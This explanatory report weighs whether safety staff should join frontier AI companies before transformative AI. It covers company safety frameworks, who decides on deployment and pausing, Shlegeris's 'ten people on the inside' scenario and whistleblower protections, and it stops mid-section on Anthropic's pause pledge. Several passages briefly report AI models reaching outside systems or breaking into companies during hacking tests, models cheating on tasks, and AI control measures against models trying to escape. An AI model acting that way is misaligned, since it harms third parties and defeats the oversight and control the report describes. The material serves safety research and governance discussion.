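# Placing safety staff inside AI companies for the decisions made just before transformative AI

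## The decisions at issue and who makes them

A frontier AI company, also called a lab, trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best-known examples. All of them employ safety staff, whose work or main concern is to prevent catastrophic harm from the company's own systems, such as help with biological weapons, large-scale cyberattacks or AI that escapes human control. People who worry about such harm disagree about whether to take these jobs. One argument for taking them, and for doing so early, is that each company will eventually face a few hard-to-reverse decisions about a dangerous system, and that it will matter who already works there. Others think that the drawbacks in the meantime outweigh this influence, or that the influence will matter little when the decisions are made.

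### Transformative AI and crunch time

The decisions at issue concern transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. Ajeya Cotra, a former AI safety grantmaker, now works at METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, recorded in October 2025, she said that AI will probably outdo the best human experts at every task a person can do remotely from a computer in the early 2030s. The period that worries her most, known as crunch time, begins when AI has fully or almost fully automated AI research at the leading company. Progress that would otherwise take ten, 20 or 30 years might then take one or two, or as little as six months. Over that period, AI systems could go from not very dangerous to beyond anyone's control.

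During crunch time a company commands a huge amount of AI labour, meaning research done by copies of its own models, and somebody has to decide how to use it. By default nearly all of it goes into making better AI. Cotra wants companies to redirect as much as they can to protection: checking that the next generation of models is honest and steerable, finding and patching software flaws before attackers find them, detecting new pathogens and scaling up vaccines and protective equipment, and helping people make better collective decisions. This conflicts with the leading company's narrow interest, because slowing down alone lets the company behind it catch up. She hopes that a clear public alarm, with perhaps six to 18 months left, would make it possible for companies to coordinate.

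OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all say, more or less explicitly, that they will use AI to make later AI safe. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the interview, notes in his summary that no company has committed to redirecting any particular fraction of its AI labour to this work. So people will have to set that fraction when the time comes, under competitive pressure.

Cotra states that her account assumes people can see the window coming and that it will last at least six months or so without any special effort to slow down. If a model went from ordinary competence to superintelligence in days or weeks, there would be no time to redirect anything. The plan also fails if the early systems are very good at AI research but useless at everything else. On whether the window has opened, Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes OpenAI in September 2026 as writing that fully autonomous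 self-improvement "is not happening today". But Anthropic's model Claude now "leads" 26% of the company's AI development tasks, according to a list of criticisms by the policy advocate Nathan Calvin that Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*.

### Deploying, pausing and sharing

A company deploys a model first to its own staff and later to customers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a research stage in sealed-off computing environments, then internal deployment, then external deployment, with a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. On 1 September 2026, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that the model Astra had met the company's "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. This means that, with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person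 guiding each step. OpenAI chose to prepare Astra for release under stronger safeguards, though it later held back Astra's successor, GPT-6.1 Astra.

People disagree about how much the internal step matters. Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor who sits on OpenAI's board, said in *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter* that most talk of governing AI concerns released products, and that he did not expect internal-only systems to become the main worry in the near future. Cotra thinks the danger could come from internal use alone, since a company could keep its best model to itself and use it to speed up its own research. An incident in 2026 lends her view some support. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI tightened its research systems after an unreleased model reached outside systems during internal cyber testing.

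Pausing means stopping or putting off the training of a model. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety*, reports that no incident prompted the delay, and that Amodei considered six weeks substantial because a few months often separate the leading American companies. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 further employees to safety projects, so the pause is partly a reallocation of human labour, similar to what Cotra wants companies to do with AI labour. She describes redirection as a way of making a pause less binary. Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in a passage quoted in KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's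 latest AI model*.

The remaining kind of decision is whether to share a system, or evidence about it, with governments or rivals. The evidence is often more sensitive. KTVU reports that Google's Gemini broke into three companies in May 2026 during a test of its hacking abilities, and that Google disclosed this in September, after an inquiry from the Wall Street Journal. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), the company "aims" to inform government authorities when the company itself judges that a model has reached a critical capability level and poses an unmitigated and material risk to public safety. Cotra adds that companies publish benchmark scores freely but guard the speed at which they make research discoveries for commercial reasons, because a fast pace invites copying and a slow one puts off investors. Google DeepMind's framework also allows the company to publish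 a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, if it concludes that the benefits outweigh the risks.

### How a decision travels

Each company works from a safety framework, a set of published rules on which capabilities trigger which safeguards. The companies differ in who makes the final decision.

At OpenAI, a decision begins with tests. The company trains its frontier models without live internet access and sets teams of its strongest models to try to break out. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches the "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and a "Critical" model needs safeguards during development, even if no release is planned. The Safety Advisory Group, made up of leaders from across the company, recommends which safeguards to require, and OpenAI's leadership can approve or reject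 the recommendation. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees the result, and in 2024 OpenAI stated that the committee had authority to delay a release until the company had addressed safety concerns. The Verge Today's *Openai independent safety board stop model releases* listed the committee's members at that time as Kolter (chair), Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, and questioned how independent it could be when all four also sat on the main board.

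OpenAI has since loosened the wording in one place. In November 2026 it wrote that its determinations "may be reviewed" with the advisory group, which does not promise that they will be. eWeek also reported in August that the company was preparing another version of the Preparedness Framework. These changes make it somewhat more important who can propose revisions to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the document with which the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The Head of Preparedness and the Head of Safety Systems may do so, as may executives and the advisory group. OpenAI presents material changes to the board committee and, for European purposes, to the board of its Irish subsidiary.

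Anthropic ties these decisions to Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in-house experts assess the risks and draft the report, and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what to do about development and deployment. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust learn of the decision afterwards. The officer, a designated member of staff, also reviews major contracts, interprets the policy and receives reports of breaches. According to AI Productivity, Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, took over the post from Sam McCandlish in October 2024.

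One important exception is that the board and the Trust must both explicitly approve the report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its own system adds little danger given what competitors already have. This is the argument a company is most likely to make in a close race, so the exception could well apply during crunch time. The Trust's other powers are indirect. It can appoint a majority of the board. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* reported that the Trust's members in October 2026 included the former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs. Since April 2026, according to Anthropic's version history (2026), the Trust can also ask for an outside review of a Risk Report and must approve the reviewers.

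The timetable is a weakness. If crunch time lasts six to 12 months, reporting every three to six months would produce one to four reports in that time. Anthropic also promises an analysis within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than earlier models, but its staff may have started using the model before the analysis is done. According to Zvi, Calvin's list includes the complaint that Anthropic's separate compliance framework has no binding provisions on internal deployment.

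Google DeepMind publishes the least about who makes these decisions. Its staff run "early warning evaluations" to see how close a model is to a critical capability level. If the model has reached one, they write a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An "appropriate governance function" must accept that argument before any external deployment or high-risk internal deployment, but the company's Frontier Safety Framework does not identify that function. Google's *AI Responsibility Update* (2026) names a Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind that approves model releases, alongside an AGI Futures Council of senior Google managers and members of Alphabet's board. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people across most kinds of intellectual work.) At a lower level, Google DeepMind (2025) describes an AGI Safety Council under the co-founder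 Shane Legg, which recommends safety measures. Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* also describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by Lila Ibrahim and Helen King, which reviews projects and advises the teams behind them. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin, which seems fair since the section is a single paragraph. It also finds that the company still relies on its own judgement with limited external accountability.

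### Advising, blocking and doing the work

A safety-minded employee could work at several points along these chains and would have a quite different kind of influence at each.

| Company | Who advises | Who can block | Who does the underlying work |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Safety Advisory Group | Company leadership; the board's Safety and Security Committee, by delaying a release | Staff who test models, contain them and monitor them |
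| Anthropic | Colleagues and trusted outsiders who comment on the draft report | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer; board and Trust where marginal risk is central | Experts who assess the risks and draft the report |
| Google DeepMind | AGI Safety Council; Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Futures Council | Launch Review forum | Staff who run evaluations and write safety cases |

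Very few of the people who can block a decision are safety staff. The clearest example of one who can is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, whose duties include approving development and deployment decisions, though the published procedure has no step for resolving a disagreement between the officer and the chief executive. Members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group advise on decisions but cannot make them.

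Most safety staff belong in the last column, but they have more influence than their place on an organisation chart suggests. Test scores alone do not show whether a model has crossed a threshold that triggers safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but it admitted that ruling this out was becoming harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Google DeepMind makes a similar concession about its own assessments. When the evidence is that unclear, whoever designs the test and writes the summary does much to shape what the chief executive believes the options are. At Anthropic, at least 200 employees also see the unredacted report, and staff can report suspected breaches of the policy anonymously. But safety staff have no means of holding a leader to an unwelcome finding.

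### The waiting argument

The case for joining early, which this report calls the waiting argument, is that a few decisions made in or just before crunch time will matter far more than the ordinary business of the years before them. The people already close to those decisions will sway them, such as the officer who must sign, the researcher whose risk assessment the chief executive trusts, or the colleague who can persuade 20 others to object. A company in a hurry will not give a newcomer such a position, and an outsider may not know that a decision is under way. On this argument, people who care about safety should therefore join now, earn trust and responsibility, and accept some drawbacks, because their later influence will be worth more than what they could achieve elsewhere in the meantime.

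Placing safety staff inside AI companies works only if four things are true of the same person at the same time. First, the person must still be employed by the company and work close enough to the decision to know about it. Even senior safety posts change hands, as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer post did about a year after the company published its first scaling policy.

The person must also have influence, either through formal authority, such as a required signature, or through standing, the informal trust that leads leaders to listen to someone regardless of title. Formal authority lasts only as long as the rule behind it, and OpenAI is rewriting its rules now. Standing depends on particular leaders staying in place and continuing to trust the person.

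Then the person must be willing to use that position when doing so requires personal sacrifice, by refusing to sign, writing an unwelcome assessment, taking a complaint to the board or going public. Being present and trusted will not change a decision if the person says nothing.

Finally, the decision must be close enough that one more person can change it. An extra person makes no difference if everyone already wants to delay, or if competition has left the leaders no room to delay. Anthropic's policy shows how much this can depend on competitors. If the company has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it commits to delaying for as long as it takes to make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. That commitment lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead.

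## The case for being inside before the decision comes

Anyone who makes the waiting argument has to explain why a company could not bring in the right people once a dangerous decision comes up. The more convincing explanations come from people who work in or closely with these companies and know how long an outsider takes to become useful there.

### What a latecomer lacks

People who join late have less information. Outsiders learn about a model from benchmark scores and published reports, sometimes months late, as with the Gemini break-ins. Employees can work with unreleased models that may be well ahead of anything public. Bilal Chughtai wrote *Reasons for and against working on technical AI safety at a frontier AI lab* (2025) just before joining a company's safety team. He also expected to learn how companies design and deploy their systems, including the bureaucracy and politics, which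 would help him predict what they would do next.

Trust probably takes longer to build. Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's work on mechanistic interpretability, the study of AI models' inner workings, told 80,000 Hours in September 2025 that a neutral technical adviser can have a lot of influence if the key decision makers trust them. The adviser has to find out who those people are, earn a reputation for good judgement, and say when a concern is scaremongering, so that leaders pay attention when the adviser finds something alarming. Someone who arrives during an emergency has no such record for leaders to judge.

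Nanda's example is his own manager, Rohin Shah, who he thinks has done much to steer Google DeepMind in safer directions this way, though praise for one's boss is weak evidence. Nanda's own career complicates the idea that influence takes years. He joined Google DeepMind expecting to be an ordinary researcher, but the team's lead stepped down a few months later and he took over. He attributes his early success mostly to luck, including entering a tiny field just as it began to grow. It mattered that he was already at the company when the post opened, even though he hadn't been there long.

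A newcomer also doesn't know which changes are feasible. Shah, who heads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, told Wiblin in December 2025 that Gemini has to satisfy perhaps 100 constraints at once, such as following instructions, running fast and speaking many languages. A change meant to improve safety can unexpectedly upset others, so the company can make only a few safety changes at a time. Nanda gives the example of researchers who find the concept of being ethical inside Gemini and want to turn it up. The extra computation would be tiny, but engineers would have to alter highly optimised code that many other teams use, and those teams would have good reason to resist. It helps to know those teams already. Nanda says that in an organisation of more than about 1,000 people, executives delegate decisions, busy decision makers rely on advisers, and various staff are responsible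 for protecting particular interests.

Cotra also expects time to be short during crunch time. Nanda thinks fixes made in a hurry to unblock a launch are often shallower than ones prepared in advance. The standard quick fix is to train the model on more examples of the behaviour the company wants, and he doesn't think this would work for a problem like deception. He wants other tools ready beforehand, and he likes safety frameworks because they create "managed crises". For example, when Gemini 2.5 Pro set off an early warning for cyberattack capabilities, people at Google DeepMind became interested in developing protections before the model was dangerous enough to need them.

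Shah is less convinced that people can prepare for the period when AI does the research. He would mostly work on current problems and adapt when the time comes. He expects AI to speed up alignment research, which aims to make AI systems do what people intend, about as much as it speeds up research on making models more capable, if companies devote the computing power to alignment. He also expects the acceleration to take years rather than months. If he is right, companies would have some time to hire and train people during it, and arriving early would matter less.

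Finally, an insider's work has fewer steps to go through before it is used. Chughtai points out that technical safety research has an impact only if it influences an important deployed system. An outside researcher depends on people who work on that system to read the research, think it good enough to change what they are doing, and then use it. Inside the company, someone in the researcher's management chain is responsible for persuading the relevant people, though Chughtai warns that this doesn't always work. The less time remains before AGI, the less outside research can be adopted.

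The best counterexample is AI control, a set of methods for preventing harm from an AI model even if the model is trying to get round its safeguards. Redwood Research, a non-profit outside the companies, did much of the early work. When Wiblin asked which outside research had been most useful to Google DeepMind, Shah named AI control. He said the company will probably use control-style arguments, in the medium term, to argue that using Gemini internally is safe. But Google DeepMind had already planned to monitor its AI systems and had staff who could see what Redwood's work added. Outside research is probably most useful to a company when someone inside is ready to use it.

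These are good reasons for a company to have experienced safety staff in place, but weaker reasons for any particular person to become one of them. Chughtai notes that many more people want these jobs than the companies can hire, and that the next candidate might be almost as good. The argument for one more person joining is stronger at a company where hardly anyone else is worried about safety.

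### Ten worried employees

Buck Shlegeris, who runs Redwood Research, thought through the case of such a company in *Ten people on the inside* (2025). He is concerned with misalignment, the danger that AI systems pursue goals their developers did not intend, and he begins with four regimes that differ in how much effort a developer makes to prevent it:

- In the "safety case" regime, the developer wants less than a 1% chance that its AI systems escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if a model tries pretty hard to subvert the safety measures. Shlegeris thinks competition will probably stop companies from being this careful.
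- In the "rushed reasonable developer" regime, the company cares about the risk but is in too much of a hurry to implement measures carefully.
- In the "rushed unreasonable developer" regime, the company is bad at implementing safety measures and unwilling to put much effort into them.
- In the "existential war" regime, the developer is fighting an enemy and would mind losing the war as much as an AI takeover, so it accepts far more risk.

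The ten people are seriously worried about catastrophe from misalignment, but they work for a rushed, unreasonable developer that talks about AI risk in general and does not take misalignment very seriously. Shlegeris finds this situation "scarily plausible", either because one company has a clear lead and is careless, or because several companies are level and at least some of them are careless.

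Shlegeris imagines that the company, like many startups, lets employees get on with things without much permission. The ten safety staff have little political capital, and their position is secure only as long as leaving them alone is easier than firing them. This limits what they can do. Their measures have to use few resources, and Shlegeris sometimes pictures the team having 3% of the company's computing power. The measures also have to be easy for everyone else to comply with, because the company will drop anything that makes other people's work harder. He therefore prefers control methods in which the safety team handles most of the complexity itself.

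Within those limits, the ten could gather concrete evidence of danger to make the company take it more seriously, add safeguards that make an escape less likely, or try to produce a model that people could reasonably trust with later decisions. They would also have allies, because far more worried people would be outside the company than inside it. If the careless company is in the lead, Shlegeris suggests that more careful rivals should perhaps prioritize safety research that the leader can adopt over making their own products safer. If several companies are tied, the ten should try to stop their own employer from causing a catastrophe and leave research for the public good to people at other companies.

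Shlegeris concludes that having ten safety staff inside a company is much better than having none. Nanda offers some support for this. He used to assume that if a step were worth taking, somebody at the company would already be taking it. He now thinks this is badly wrong, because people are busy and companies generally employ nobody whose whole job is to look for steps that others have missed. He says that without a safety team, many safety improvements that no one opposes would happen very late or never.

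However, the ten have no say in whether the company deploys a dangerous model or pauses. By the time Shlegeris's scenario begins, the leaders have more or less decided to press on. His essay argues well for having capable people present during the dangerous period, but it does less to show that they could change the leaders' minds. They would be most likely to do so by gathering evidence, but one reader commented that an irresponsible company might block publication of that evidence or prevent the research altogether.

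Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (June 2026) covers companies with "limited political will", which do not share the views of their safety-minded staff but let those staff influence them somewhat. Some of these companies will agree to safety measures up to a certain limit of money, computing power or inconvenience. The staff then have, in effect, a small budget, and they do best by asking for the measures that remove the most risk for the resources and inconvenience involved.

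### The dispute over what ten people could do

Several commenters on Shlegeris's essay thought he was too hopeful. Shah's main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" leave other people's work undisturbed, since even finding out what is going on means bothering somebody. Another commenter agreed, explaining that engineers tend to get a system just about working and then move on, so anybody who wants to change it has to offer a benefit that makes up for the risk of breaking it. Shah later allowed one likely exception, checking the company's internal use of its AI systems after the event. This would still get in some people's way, but the ten might manage it, especially if the checks also gave the company analysis it wanted.

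Shlegeris and Shah also disagreed about how much of the company's compute the ten would get. If the company has about 1,000 researchers, ten of them make up 1%. Shlegeris had raised his estimate to 3% after an argument from a commenter who appears to be Ryan Greenblatt, with whom he had developed many of the essay's ideas. The commenter argued that some requests for compute would look reasonable from several points of view, such as monitoring internal use or adapting a model to give forecasts and advice. Shah estimated about 0.3%. He reasoned that safety teams need less compute than teams building more capable models, and that the company should expect less benefit from the ten's work than from everyone else's, or other researchers would already be doing it.

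Another commenter compared the 3% with OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI promised the team 20% of the compute it had secured at the time, spread over four years, and failed to deliver it. The commenter thought 3% of a company's total compute was probably more than OpenAI had promised, and asked whether a careless company in a hurry would give so much to people working on a problem it did not care about. That seems a fair point against the 3%. Shah's estimate is a tenth of Shlegeris's, but he did not think the difference mattered much, because a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

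Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who works at Anthropic, wrote that Shlegeris "far overestimates" the influence and resources that worried staff would have at such a company. He was discussing safety staff who had quit. His impression was that only one or two had left in protest at poor safety policies, and that those who did had not considered staying viable. Another commenter replied that staying would have been viable for someone willing to tolerate an unpleasant workplace and focus on putting safeguards in place. Perhaps both are right, since few people may be willing to do that for years.

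Shlegeris replied that Shah was relying too much on his experience of Google, whose production systems are more complicated than most. He also conceded that at least some of the ten would need "serious hustle and political savvy", which is unusual among people who work on AI safety. Shah granted that a really well-chosen ten might achieve something, but he saw no reason to expect that and thought ten safety researchers picked at random probably wouldn't accomplish much. Their remaining disagreement is largely about who the ten are likely to be. This gives the waiting argument some support, because people who already know how a company works are more likely to be useful.

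Nanda gives similar advice. He wants every frontier company to have an excellent safety team, but he thinks many people would have little effect at a company with less interest in safety. The people who might have an effect there are experienced at working in organisations, good at making their own opportunities, and able to get on with colleagues they disagree with about important things. They must also be good at keeping their own opinions, which Nanda finds hard himself. He says anyone who is no better at it than he is should probably not take such a job.

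Nanda suggests that the ten look for work that also serves the company's commercial interests, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning to catch it cheating on tasks. The same tools could later support stricter safeguards. But a participant in *Bronson Schoen's Shortform*, a discussion thread, argued that the ten should prioritize work that the teams building more capable models would not do anyway. Nanda's answer to this kind of objection is that companies do fix commercially important problems, but late and in a rush, so a safety team adds most by starting six or 12 months earlier. This is plausible for problems the company has yet to notice, but the ten may not add much on problems it already plans to fix.

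Shlegeris's argument is also much weaker for a company that already has many safety staff. When a reader asked whether fewer people should resign over poor safety policies, he said he usually advises people against leaving a company with very few safety staff, depending on their skills. He added that this did not apply to Anthropic, where many others would try to introduce reasonable safeguards and one more person would make much less difference. A job there could still make sense, especially for someone whose research other companies could use.

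### Late decisions and daily work

Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, after nearly seven years at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. In a post about the move, he accepts that Anthropic may be taking too much of the AI safety community's talent and says he is mostly "biting the bullet" on making this worse. He went mainly to help write the document, known as a constitution or model spec, that sets out the character and behaviour Anthropic wants its model Claude to have. As a philosopher, he thought he was especially well suited to this work. He also hoped to see first-hand how frontier AI development works, after years of writing about it from a distance.

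He takes seriously the objection that this is the wrong problem. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their instructions, in which case better instructions would not help much. He replies that a model could cause a catastrophe while obeying badly written instructions, and that what the document says may affect how well a model learns to follow it. The document also matters for other dangers, such as people using AI to seize power.

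Carlsmith joins Anthropic with reservations. He thinks advanced AI has a double-digit percentage chance of destroying humanity's future, and that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He can imagine a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would. That would be a decisive moment, a short period in which the company makes a choice that is hard to undo. But he doesn't say he is joining to be there for it. He expects to be useful straight away, and to leave if he turns out to be wrong.

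As a precaution, he intends to arrange his spending and financial commitments so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose their value. Chughtai explains that this matters because Anthropic's employees can rarely sell their shares, and because companies release shares to staff over time, which can tempt people to stay longer than they otherwise would.

Carlsmith settled the rules on public writing before he started. Anthropic must approve what he publishes about his work there. On everything else, including AI, he can write freely as long as he makes clear that he speaks only for himself, and he keeps the communications staff informally up to date on what he plans to write about AI. If he finds he cannot do roughly the public writing he wants, he will treat that as a strong reason to leave. He also plans to stay in touch with people with a range of opinions about AI.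 He published many of his main beliefs before joining, so others can see whether they change.

These are sensible measures, all within Carlsmith's control, and they affect whether someone will still be willing to act when doing so requires personal sacrifice. But he admits that informal social pressure can restrict what people say even when the rules allow it, and he will not promise that his opinions won't move closer to his colleagues'. Chughtai warns that such changes can happen slowly, without the person noticing. Savings make it easier to resign, but they don't help if the person no longer sees a reason to leave.

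Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, bases his argument on what a company can do rather than what one employee can. In an interview recorded in July 2025, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he said that some ways of reducing risk are open only to a competitive frontier company. It can develop safety measures practical enough for its rivals to copy. If being responsible helps it recruit, competitors come under pressure to improve. And because it has the most powerful models, it can study their dangers and tell the world about them. Much of this depends on a low "safety tax", which is what a company gives up in money, speed or performance to be careful. If Karnofsky is right that it can be low, a careful company could supply the sort of measures that Shlegeris's ten people need at a careless one.

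The usual objection is that a safety-minded company speeds up the race. Karnofsky replies that too many people in AI do not want to slow down, whatever others do. He thinks Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it withdrew, and would find it easier to recruit. Even if everyone who shares his worries stayed away from AI companies, he expects that progress would slow only slightly and the world would be worse off on balance. This is a guess about how other people would behave, and he has a large financial interest in Anthropic, since his wife co-founded it and is its president. He also says that outside groups have advantages of their own and can do just as much good, and that the risk cannot become really low unless governments play an important part.

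Like Carlsmith, Karnofsky argues mainly from daily work. He also considers late events, since he thinks even a few months of roughly human-level AI could supply "millions of person-years" of labour, some of it for safety research, but most of the projects he recommends are useful now. Chughtai also argues mostly from daily work, and adds that short timelines make it more valuable to be inside. Nanda relies on both daily work and late events, because the trusted adviser he describes is useful every week and most useful when something alarming turns up. Shlegeris, like Cotra, puts most weight on the late period, though he wants people to use it to build safeguards more than to sway executives.

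The difference affects how much a person stands to lose by joining. Carlsmith could leave after two years, before any decisive moment, and still have improved the document that shapes Claude's behaviour. Someone who joins mainly to be present for a late decision gets much less out of the job if they leave before it comes, or if it never comes.

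## The case for using influence now and fixing it in rules

Safety staff may leave or lose their influence before a decisive moment, so one alternative to saving that influence is to use it now. A trusted adviser can resign, fall out with a new manager or move to another team, and a company whose AI does much of the research may need its researchers less. On this view, safety staff should take jobs that are worth doing this year and use their influence to change how the company makes decisions, in ways that will last after they leave.

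### Advice for people joining and people already there

80,000 Hours gives the first half of this advice in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?*, a career review published in June 2023 and substantially updated in August 2024. Its overall recommendation is "it's complicated", but it favours some jobs, including technical safety research, information security, some governance work, and designing a company's release processes. Its reasons concern the work itself and are much the same as Chughtai's. 80,000 Hours thinks such a job can reduce risk even if the company as a whole increases it. It expects most other jobs at these companies mainly to speed up AI.

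80,000 Hours is much less enthusiastic about joining a company to influence its culture or decisions. It says this "probably shouldn't be a big reason" to take a job there, although any influence is a bonus for someone who plans to do good in other ways too. Employees can complain internally, blow the whistle or resign, but 80,000 Hours expects that in many cases this won't make a difference, or could backfire. Someone who argues badly for caution may convince colleagues that the case for it is weak. The organisation guesses that staff should spend almost all their time doing their jobs well, because criticism is more persuasive from a high performer.

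80,000 Hours also considers something close to the waiting argument, in a note about jobs that do some harm. An anonymous adviser argued that one more person working on AI capabilities barely matters, since around 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a major machine learning conference, in 2021. The adviser added that this person might later lead a new area of safety research, and would be better placed to shape decisions nearer the "critical period". 80,000 Hours does not rule this argument out, but it is wary of it because people can use such reasoning to justify unethical actions, and it generally recommends trying hard to build the same skills elsewhere.

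80,000 Hours gives more urgent advice to people who already work at these companies. Its page *What should you do next?*, which is undated but has a reading list that includes works from 2026, tells them they have rare expertise and influence that "may disappear soon". It gives three examples from OpenAI. Current employees raised concerns about the company's political activities, and OpenAI responded with clarifications and commitments. Jade Leung, who used to lead governance work there, is now chief technology officer of the UK government's AI Security Institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former policy researcher, founded the AI Futures Project and co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*.

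Only the employees in the first example used influence within the company. Leung and Kokotajlo used what they had learned there after leaving, so they are better evidence for gaining expertise than for keeping a position close to the decision. Still, the advice not to join mainly for influence is compatible with the advice that those who have influence should use it soon.

Ben Todd, co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave one reason for hurrying in *Your Biggest Lever*, a May 2026 episode of the podcast The Cognitive Revolution. He said that people who disagree with a company's mission tend to quit within a couple of years, and that pretty much everyone at OpenAI who was especially worried about safety had left. The second claim sounds exaggerated, since OpenAI still employs many safety researchers. Todd wants anyone who joins a company they distrust to have a concrete strategy and to know why they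 need to be inside to carry it out. He also suggests that they write down in advance how they will respond to particular events and share this with friends, because standards slip gradually.

Todd calculates that someone who spends a year becoming 20% more productive needs roughly four or five years to make up for the lost time. Building up influence for later therefore makes less sense as the remaining time shrinks. But Todd also expects the best opportunities for people who focus on AI to come in the years just before and after AGI, and he advises planning for at least five to ten years. He would not want everyone to use all their influence now.

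### How personal influence becomes a rule

Suppose a researcher thinks that a future model could help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the chief executive listens. Without a rule, the researcher has to win the same argument for every new model, and the next person in the job may not win it.

The first step is to write a threshold into the company's safety framework. If a model can give this kind of help, the company must put particular safeguards in place before releasing it. People can then have the argument before a launch depends on it. Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, describes how this worked at Anthropic, where he advised on the policy. To stop people tricking its models into helping with such weapons, the company had to build classifiers, filters that detect dangerous requests and answers. It then had to run them cheaply, deal with customers whose harmless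 requests they blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure that partners selling its models used the same filters. This required many busy departments to cooperate. Everyone knew that the leadership had publicly committed to the goal, so anyone who endangered it met resistance. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have protected its models as well without something like this policy, though he is unsure whether the result justified all the effort.

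Someone then has to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold, so the second step is a required sign-off. At Anthropic, the Responsible Scaling Officer is responsible for this, so the researcher has a colleague whose job is to consider the warning and whose approval the company needs. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the officer also oversees whether the work has enough resources, which a researcher with only informal influence would have to ask for.

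A reporting line to the board gives the researcher another way to object if the officer is wrong or gives in to the chief executive. Anthropic lets staff choose who receives a complaint that the company has broken its policy, and at least one option must be an executive who does not report to the officer. If the complaint is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The board gets quarterly updates on all complaints, including those the company could not substantiate, and prompt notice of any substantiated complaint that involves a material safety risk.

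Board members still depend largely on what the company tells them, so some people also want outside evaluators to have a right of access. An evaluator who can see internal documents and talk to staff can check whether the researcher's warning reached the final report. The evaluator's career also does not depend on the chief executive, unless the company is an important customer.

The last step is legal protection for whistleblowers, in case the company punishes the researcher for speaking. Until May 2024, according to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing employees to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed. It stopped after a public outcry. Anthropic promises to protect staff who report breaches from retaliation, and not to use such agreements to stop anyone from raising safety concerns in public.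 These promises are useful, but the company can withdraw them, while a law would still apply if the leadership changed its mind.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, suggests stronger protections for staff who raise safety concerns. Her proposals are for a possible AGI project run by the US government, so the legal ones would not carry over directly to private companies. She wants a dissent channel that must resolve safety concerns, with a representative who speaks for dissenters so that they can stay anonymous. She would also consider changing the legal test for protection from the "substantial and specific danger" required by a 2013 defence act to a reasonable belief that a disclosure would make a catastrophe less likely. This would matter a great deal in AI, where an employee may have good reason to worry long before anyone can prove a specific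 danger.

Company rules can also turn into law. Anthropic says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of its first policy, and that these voluntary standards helped inform rules in California, New York and the European Union that require companies to publish such frameworks. 80,000 Hours also says Anthropic's policy seems to have influenced both companies. Karnofsky observes that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. This is probably the best argument for writing rules early, because a practice that began with a few employees could bind companies where none of them worked. But he thinks governments have not yet come close to requiring specific, ambitious safeguards, or a pause under certain conditions.

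### What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a good test of how long such rules last, because safety-minded people wrote it and the company took it seriously. The first version, from September 2023, set out AI Safety Levels, which require stricter safeguards as models become more capable. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the company as writing that this system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" if its models outpaced its ability to follow the necessary safety procedures. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still describes the 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable.

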